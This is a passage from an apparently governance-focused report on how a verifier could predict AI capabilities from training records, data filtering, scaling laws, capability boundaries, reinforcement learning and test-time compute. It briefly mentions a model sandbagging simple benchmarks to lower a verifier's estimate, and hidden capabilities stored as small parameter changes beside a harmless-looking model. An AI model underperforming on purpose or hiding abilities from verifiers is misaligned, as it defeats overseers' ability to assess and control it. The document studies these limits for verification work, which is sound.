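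The filtered models also did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, since they could still understand and use facts they had not learned. No safeguard in the study withstood a combination of fine-tuning and supplied passages. A verifier could use filtering as evidence of what a model can answer without reference material, but not of what it could do with a search tool.

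In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance.

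Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend for models of protein sequences, where removing viral proteins mainly reduced performance on tasks involving viruses. It is uncertain whether the trend continues at much larger sizes. Rathi and Radford suggest it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

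The two language-model studies differ on how well document filtering resists fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after pre-training. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method of removing knowledge from a finished model, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and safeguards, and the first measured test scores while the second measured loss. A verifier couldn't yet say how much fine-tuning a given filter would withstand.

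Filters also make mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from short French phrases in English documents, although its training data was supposed to be English. A verifier reading a list of GPT-2's sources would have thought the model had no ability in French.

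Developers may be able to get stronger results than filtering alone provides. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model to become worse at predicting it. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates knowledge of a subject in a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. This works better than filtering when some of the data is mislabeled. However, it gives a verifier less assurance than filtering does, because the developer could keep a copy of the model from before the removal.

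These results are better evidence that a model lacks knowledge than that it lacks an ability. They also concern factual knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues think comes from a small part of the training data. Skill at breaking into computer systems may depend much more on data about ordinary programming, and a developer could hardly remove all of that data without ruining the model for legitimate work.

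### What a data manifest needs to contain

A data manifest is the part of the training record that describes the data. It would need at least the entries in this table to be useful for predicting capabilities.

| Entry | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Sources, with the number of tokens from each and any repeats | The mixture affects how loss relates to ability |
| Stage of training at which the model saw each source | A short final stage may be much more specialised; in *Deep Ignorance*, 30% of it was academic text |
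| Rules for removing duplicates and low-quality text | Two corpora from the same sources can produce different models |
| Questions and instructions that resemble tests | Practice can raise scores without adding knowledge |
| Safety filters, with their thresholds, error rates and samples of what they kept and removed | A small amount of missed text may be enough to teach a subject |
| Synthetic text, with the model that wrote it, its instructions and its source material | The writing model can add knowledge that the original sources lacked |
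| How training used each part of the data | In *DETER*, training on medical text reduced the model's knowledge of medicine |

Developers publish much less than this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

Synthetic text needs particular care because a developer could filter virology out of its web data and then reintroduce it in text written by another model. If the writing model is stronger than the one in training, its text can also pass on some of its abilities, a process called distillation. Knowing the text's purpose is not enough to predict its effect. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite biology papers with deliberate errors, expecting training on them to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further.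 Instead, the models' scores on dangerous biology often rose. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Even a detailed manifest can't prove that a subject is absent, so the verifier would also need to search the data itself, perhaps inside the developer's facility. If 0.002% of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens were about a dangerous subject, that would be 310 million tokens, slightly more than the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. To be 95% confident that the share was below 0.002%, a verifier would have to check about 150,000 random passages of equal length and find nothing. Software could do this quickly, but the result would be trustworthy only if the software recognised the subject reliably and the developer had trained on the data it presented.

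## Statistical studies across many released models

The experiments described so far mostly used models that researchers trained for the purpose. Companies and hobbyists have also released thousands of models, and researchers can fit a scaling law to these without training any new ones. This is called an observational scaling law. Because it covers many training recipes, it suits a verifier who doesn't know the recipe of the model under inspection. But released models differ in data, size and post-training all at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in their scores.

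### From a table of scores to a prediction

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The models had only been pre-trained. They came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that share a recipe, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

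A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others, so the eight scores are largely redundant. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97%.

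Within a family, each component S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some training recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. The line for the first component fitted every family with an R² above 0.9.

An S-shaped curve then converts the three components into a score on the target task:

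Accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

All families share the same α and β values, so one curve can be fitted to dozens of models, whereas a single family usually has only three to five. Ruan and colleagues also express each model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. If the sum inside σ rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute, for example, and a newer family's line is 0.5 above Llama 2's, then a model from the newer family trained with 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

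### Predicting abrupt abilities and agents

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicting the scores of the other 30. The targets included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Several of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores on the arithmetic tasks, so the researchers made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value.

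With so many models on one scale, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. The method could often use models that scored only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would start to rise. Predictions based on compute alone had much larger errors, probably because the same amount of compute produces different capabilities in different model families. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas' predictions were accurate for these too.

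The team made similar predictions for AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agentic tasks. They held out the top 10% of models on each and accurately predicted their scores from those of clearly weaker models. Programming skill received a large weight in both predictions. This is encouraging for an agreement on agentic abilities, but the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and three results are too few to show how often the method would fail.

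All these predictions infer the stronger model's difficult skills from its own scores on simple benchmarks, so someone still has to run the model. A verifier who is allowed to run harmless tests could use this method to estimate a dangerous skill without testing it directly, although sandbagging on the simple benchmarks would lower the estimate. Fitting the curve to 12 well-chosen models gave almost the same results as fitting it to all 47.

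A verifier who has only the training record must calculate S from compute, which requires θ and ν for the model's family. Estimating them would take at least two smaller models trained with the same recipe. If the recipe is new and the developer supplies no smaller models, the verifier could assume that it matches the most efficient known family, but, as with loss, an unpublished recipe might do better.

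### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one component explains most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise their capability fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a number of this kind. Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken every test, which is rarely true of models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem with a method from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Their formula is

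Score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ))

where Cₘ is here the model's capability (not its compute), Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αᵦ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

In an invented example, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the easy test and model B only the hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points below the hard test's. Model B is therefore 40 points above model A, even though they have no test in common.

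Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version estimates a range of plausible values for each model and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

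The fit uses only benchmark scores, so a verifier can study how the index depends on training compute without the circularity that affected Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores. The verifier could also convert a predicted index value into an expected score on each benchmark, though some benchmarks require a more precise prediction than others. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult benchmarks, going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

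### Why benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI compared model rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. The correlations are high partly because more compute and newer methods tend to improve most scores together. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks whose results cover many years will correlate strongly with each other. Rankings may correlate less among models released within a few months of each other.

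If a verifier were comparing several current frontier models, the overall correlation would overstate how well one of their scores predicts another. Developers also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four skills, partly because a single scale of difficulty can't represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

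The index does contain information about longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship between capability score and time horizon using about 60% of the models with a known time horizon. This relationship predicted the logarithm of the time horizon for the remaining models with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A prediction of general capability may therefore be more useful than a prediction of any one score, unless the agreement concerns a skill in which developers can specialise.

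### Estimating the top of the range

The ECI and Ruan's curves give best guesses. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an upper limit by estimating how high models score after post-training at each level of pre-training compute. The researchers used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and tested 2,400 more models themselves.

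An ordinary fit passes through the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression, which can draw a line near the top. The fitting program chooses the line that minimises a total cost, and each model contributes

0.98 × (score − line) if it is above the line

0.02 × (line − score) if it is below

A model 10 points above the line therefore costs 9.8, while one 10 points below costs only 0.2. Raising the line slightly saves 0.98 for every model above it and adds 0.02 for every model below. These effects balance when there are 49 models below the line for each one above, so the best line has 98% of the models below it and 2% above. Zhang and colleagues call this line a capability boundary and give it an S-shape:

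Boundary = y₀ + h × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the boundary, h is how far it rises, and b cannot be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute increases.

The researchers did not use the best score at each level of compute because that score tends to rise as people try more models and can depend on a single outlier. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such isolated results may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions, but they did not investigate this one. A developer planning a budget can reasonably ignore it, but a verifier would first want to know whether the ability was real.

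The table gives their estimates for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of Kimi K2's compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Some early movement |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% | Mostly stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU with ten options | 56% | Mostly stable |
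| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long texts | 54% | Mostly stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Mostly stable |

### Whether the boundary holds for later models

A boundary fitted to old models is useful to a verifier only if new models stay below it. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a boundary to each period and tested it on the next. They measured the coverage error, which is the share of new models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98%. For example, if 95% of new models are at or below the boundary, the coverage error is −3 percentage points.

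On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 points, meaning that between 0% and 4% of new models exceeded the boundary, compared with the intended 2%. Across all six benchmarks, the error measured separately at different levels of compute averaged 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat boundary that ignored compute. Knowing the compute therefore helped, but perhaps less than one would expect.

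The 2,400 additional models extended the test to releases up to March 2026 and to new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old boundaries were still above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen mostly among models with a lot of compute.

In a separate fit by model size and release date, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A verifier who used the early models to set a permanent limit on mathematical ability would have set it far too low. Part of the rise may be due to longer training, which adds compute without changing a model's size. Better post-training probably also contributed, because it improved MATH and IFEval scores much more than scores on the other four benchmarks.

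The same fit gives a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks with a stable boundary. The two findings are compatible because the stability tests compared consecutive periods at fixed compute, while this fit covers the whole span of the data at fixed model size. But a verifier could easily mistake stability over a few months for a lasting limit.

### Comparing the boundary with Kimi K2

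These estimates did not use Kimi K2, so its published scores are a further test of them. The table compares the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP with the scores in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, the documentation released with the model.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | K2 before post-training | K2 after post-training | Difference in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42% | 48% | 75% | Moonshot used only the Diamond subset |
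| MMLU-Pro | 56% | 69% | 81% | None reported |
| MATH | 54% | 70% | 97% | The boundary covers Level 5 only; the 97% is for a set called MATH-500 |
| IFEval | 83% | – | 90% | None reported |

K2 is above the boundary in every case, and after post-training it is 33 points above it on GPQA. Some of the gap is expected because K2 used about three times the compute that these boundary values correspond to. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the boundary at K2's level of compute, but their fit by model size implies that tripling a model's size would raise the MMLU-Pro boundary from 56% to about 68%. If tripling the compute has a similar effect, K2 was close to the boundary before post-training and well above it afterwards.

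The scores also come from different kinds of test. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists GPQA as a multiple-choice test with no worked examples in the prompt. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard uses only the probabilities of the listed options, so the model cannot reason in writing. Moonshot, by contrast, let the post-trained K2 write up to about 8,000 tokens per answer. A results file from Hugging Face shows that the leaderboard's GPQA score also combines the Diamond subset with two larger sets of questions.

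On MATH, the leaderboard requires answers to be worded in a particular way. When the user ChuckMcSneed questioned the model's low score in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the leaderboard's staff replied that it had not followed the expected format, and that even mathematically correct answers counted as wrong if they did not match it. This can have a large effect on a score. In *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, another user, diegottt, compared the developer's results for a Qwen2.5 model with the leaderboard's. The developer reported 80 on MATH and 45.5 on GPQA, while the leaderboard reported 0 and 9.62.

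The 9.62 is on a scale where guessing counts as 0, and it corresponds to about 32% of questions answered correctly. The two testing methods therefore gave GPQA scores about 13 points apart for one model. A gap of that size would explain less than half of K2's 33 points, although the effect may be larger for a model that reasons better. No model scores above 47% on GPQA in a copy of the leaderboard's results published by Hugging Face, so the testing method may have kept scores low.

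Comparing scores on the Diamond subset alone avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI estimates that DBRX, an older model from the American company Databricks, was trained with 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly less than K2. DBRX scored 30% when told to think step by step, while K2 scored 75%. The prompts may still have differed, but that is a very large gap for two models with nearly the same training compute.

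This comparison shows that the boundary would give a verifier little protection. If an agreement had treated 42% as the highest GPQA score possible with K2's compute, a model could have exceeded that limit by a wide margin with ordinary post-training and a few thousand tokens of written reasoning. The comparison doesn't rule out that the boundary is right for the leaderboard's own tests, because nobody has published K2's scores under identical conditions.

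### Limits of the boundary as an upper limit

Zhang and colleagues designed the boundary to describe what a developer can reliably achieve with common methods, not the best that a determined developer could do. They note that the true boundary may be above their estimate if an uncommon recipe consistently gives higher scores, and that a new recipe would become visible only when later models exceeded the boundary too often. A verifier would then learn of the improvement only after developers had used it.

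Even with perfect coverage, 2% of models exceed the boundary by design, or about 100 out of 5,000. A developer can also make many versions of a model and keep the best, as it could with random seeds. Fine-tuning each version from the same base model is much cheaper than a full training run.

A 99.9% boundary would allow fewer exceptions, but the models are not all independent evidence, because many share a base model. Llama 3 8B was the base for 633 models on the leaderboard, all with the same pre-training compute. Far fewer models are built on large bases. Llama 3 70B, for example, was the base for 26 models in the first period. In a group of 26, only about half a model would be expected above a 98% boundary, so the boundary's position there depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on results at other levels of compute.

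To avoid extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues also limited the tests over time to levels of compute that appeared in both the earlier and the later period. Their results therefore don't show whether the boundary would hold for a model larger than any in the data, which is probably the kind of model that would concern a verifier most.

Compute also predicts some skills better than others. When the researchers reduced the six benchmarks to principal components, as Ruan and colleagues had done, only the first component rose clearly with compute. The boundaries for the second and third were almost flat, which suggests that compute is a poor predictor of whether a model is unusually strong in one area.

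The evidence is even thinner for frontier models. In a smaller set of results that included many closed models, the boundary on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock high-school mathematics competition showed no such pattern. Most developers of closed models do not disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI staff, in a discussion of the group's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, note that compute data is much more limited for these models, especially recent ones. A verifier with access to genuine training records would have the missing data and could fit a boundary to frontier models directly, though there are far fewer of them than models on a public leaderboard.

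## Gains from post-training and from computation at the time of use

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many tasks, including coding and search. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A verifier who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order.

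Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found better ways to use post-training to make models reason before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It was also far cheaper, because at a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training raises total compute by only 2%. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an older one with $200 million of pre-training.

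OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on large models, and because it was under time pressure from competitors.

The compute figures for both models are uncertain, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data that varies by benchmark. The comparison covers only the final training runs, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It also expected the gains that need little extra compute to run out, because tripling post-training adds a lot of compute once post-training makes up a large share of the total. But even one change like this in how models are trained can make a verifier's forecast badly wrong. Better post-training may also partly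 explain why the mathematics boundary estimated by Zhang and colleagues rose.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, the training process then calculates

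advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

for each attempt, using the average and standard deviation for that problem. It makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. A model's existing abilities therefore have a large effect on what it can learn this way.

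The number of training problems can be a poor guide to how much a model gains from training. A project called LIMR selected 1,400 problems from a set of 8,500 and matched the results of training on the full set. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) later used a single problem.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 chip-hours studying how scores rise during this kind of training. They found that the pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

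R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the curve's ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B sets the curve's steepness. With B = 2, which is close to the value for the team's own recipe, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid.

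A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts cover a two- to threefold increase in compute, with a fixed model and fixed training data, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

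The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better early in training ended up worse. The mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and outperformed it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

A verifier who sees only the start of a run can't estimate the ceiling well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their runs were too short to identify the ceiling, so they instead fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which can't provide an upper limit.

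### Whether the base model limits what training can add

On one prominent view, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The evidence is that the base model often catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

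pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A base model that solves a problem only 0.5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If this view were right, a verifier could run the pre-trained checkpoint many times on each problem and treat the problems the checkpoint never solved as beyond the reach of reinforcement learning.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effect of training on scores with many attempts varies by task. They trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, the trained model scored higher than its base model with one attempt but lower with 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training raised Qwen's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The base model's 34% with 1,024 attempts would have been a safe upper limit for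 the trained model's score with one attempt, but too low for its score with 1,024.

Shen and colleagues studied the question with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

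Their results are more encouraging for a verifier who wants a best guess. Pre-training loss was a good predictor of the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pre-training also improved faster. The team saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, but nobody has shown that it holds at the scale of frontier models.

A verifier with access to a checkpoint could improve on this guess:

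- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with higher pass@k (success within k attempts) generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.
- *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns against using the score after fine-tuning on examples. Repeating the examples can raise that score while the model overfits, which leaves less to gain later. Loss on held-out examples and pass@k at large k were better predictors.
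- *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent runs from the same base model tended to fix the same problems. The results of one existing post-trained checkpoint predicted which ones better than any signal available beforehand.

A model's size alone can also be a poor guide to its gains from post-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on medical conversations in which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned faster than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

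### How much information the rewards contain

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. In pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides

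H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens provides at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord puts the overall reduction at a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

These are maximum amounts of information, and Ord acknowledges that they may matter less than they seem. Partial credit can provide more than one bit, and knowing whether an attempt worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a web comment. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow improvements. Pre-training improved models at thousands of things nobody had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning may mostly improve the skills developers choose to train.

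If so, a verifier could learn a lot from a list of the training tasks. But experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that effects on other skills are hard to predict. After training on the same mathematics problems, the Qwen and Gemma models moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

Ord argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well, and that the gain is smaller when the length of the answer stays the same. Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long. If so, a verifier who knew everything about a model's training would still be missing a large part of the explanation for its performance.

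### How little further training can bring out

A small amount of information can greatly improve a model's performance on a task if the model already has the underlying ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models while allowing only a small number of randomly chosen parameters to change. Changing 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

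At two bytes per parameter, 100 changed values take up 200 bytes. Someone could keep a harmless-looking model and store the changed values separately. Finding these values still takes training compute and suitable examples, though possibly very few. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance.

*Bits That Count* also offers a way to tell whether fine-tuning is bringing out an existing ability or teaching a new one. The method measures how much generalisable information the model absorbs during fine-tuning, since teaching an ability takes orders of magnitude more than bringing one out. A verifier with access to a checkpoint could apply this test by fine-tuning it on a dangerous task. If the model had to absorb a lot of information to improve, it probably lacked the ability beforehand, though a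 determined developer might still be able to teach it.

The risk continues after a developer releases a model. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out hidden capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when someone runs it, for example for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. It isn't in the training record because it depends on decisions users make after training.

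In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That would be about 5.4 points per doubling, and at the same rate a budget of 100 million would give about 35%.

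Long attempts are cheap compared with training. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 50-million-token run with Kimi K2 would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, ignoring the extra compute that long texts require, or about a millionth of K2's training compute. Limits on hardware could reduce the number of such attempts a state makes, but could not prevent it from making one.

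Models also seem able to complete longer tasks when given a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the length that a model can complete 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving at a limit of 100 million tokens.

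More tokens don't help with every task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they used budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. Scores kept rising on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on software tasks in TerminalBench. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. That would be a problem for a verifier concerned with hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and so would benefit from extra compute.

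The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so extra compute can achieve at least as much as they found. Newer models usually gained more from large amounts of compute than older ones. A verifier who measured the benefit on older models would therefore tend to underestimate it for the next model.

### Agents that improve while they work

An agent can also learn from feedback during a task without any change to its parameters. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, tested this on 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours and could submit their work for scoring along the way. Their average best score so far followed a curve much like the one for reinforcement learning:

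S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is working time, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. A verifier who stopped the test after two hours would have missed almost a quarter of the final score.

Some of this improvement could come from having more chances to succeed. To check, ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so the agent benefited from its earlier work.

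Curves fitted to the first 6.5 of 12 hours predicted average scores for the remaining hours to within about one point. This is useful for a best guess, but the forecast less than doubles the time covered. Scores on individual tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, so the smooth curve for the average doesn't apply to a single dangerous task. *EdgeBench* also cautions that S_max may not be an absolute upper limit.

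The benefit of working time has grown quickly. On 18 tasks where models had similar starting scores, the gain in the first two hours rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

### Exchanging training compute for test-time compute

Longer reasoning might let a small model match a much larger one, which would weaken any limit based on training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examined this using published benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. The article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the ratio of these token counts is about 14.

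Scores eventually stopped rising as token use increased, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what longer reasoning can achieve. This is the best evidence here for an upper limit, but it comes from comparing existing models that differ in many other ways. Newer models could also generally use more tokens productively, so a plateau in older models may not apply to them.

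The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench.

### Distillation and inherited compute

A student model can gain abilities through distillation that its stronger teacher needed an enormous amount of compute to learn, but the student's training compute doesn't include the teacher's.

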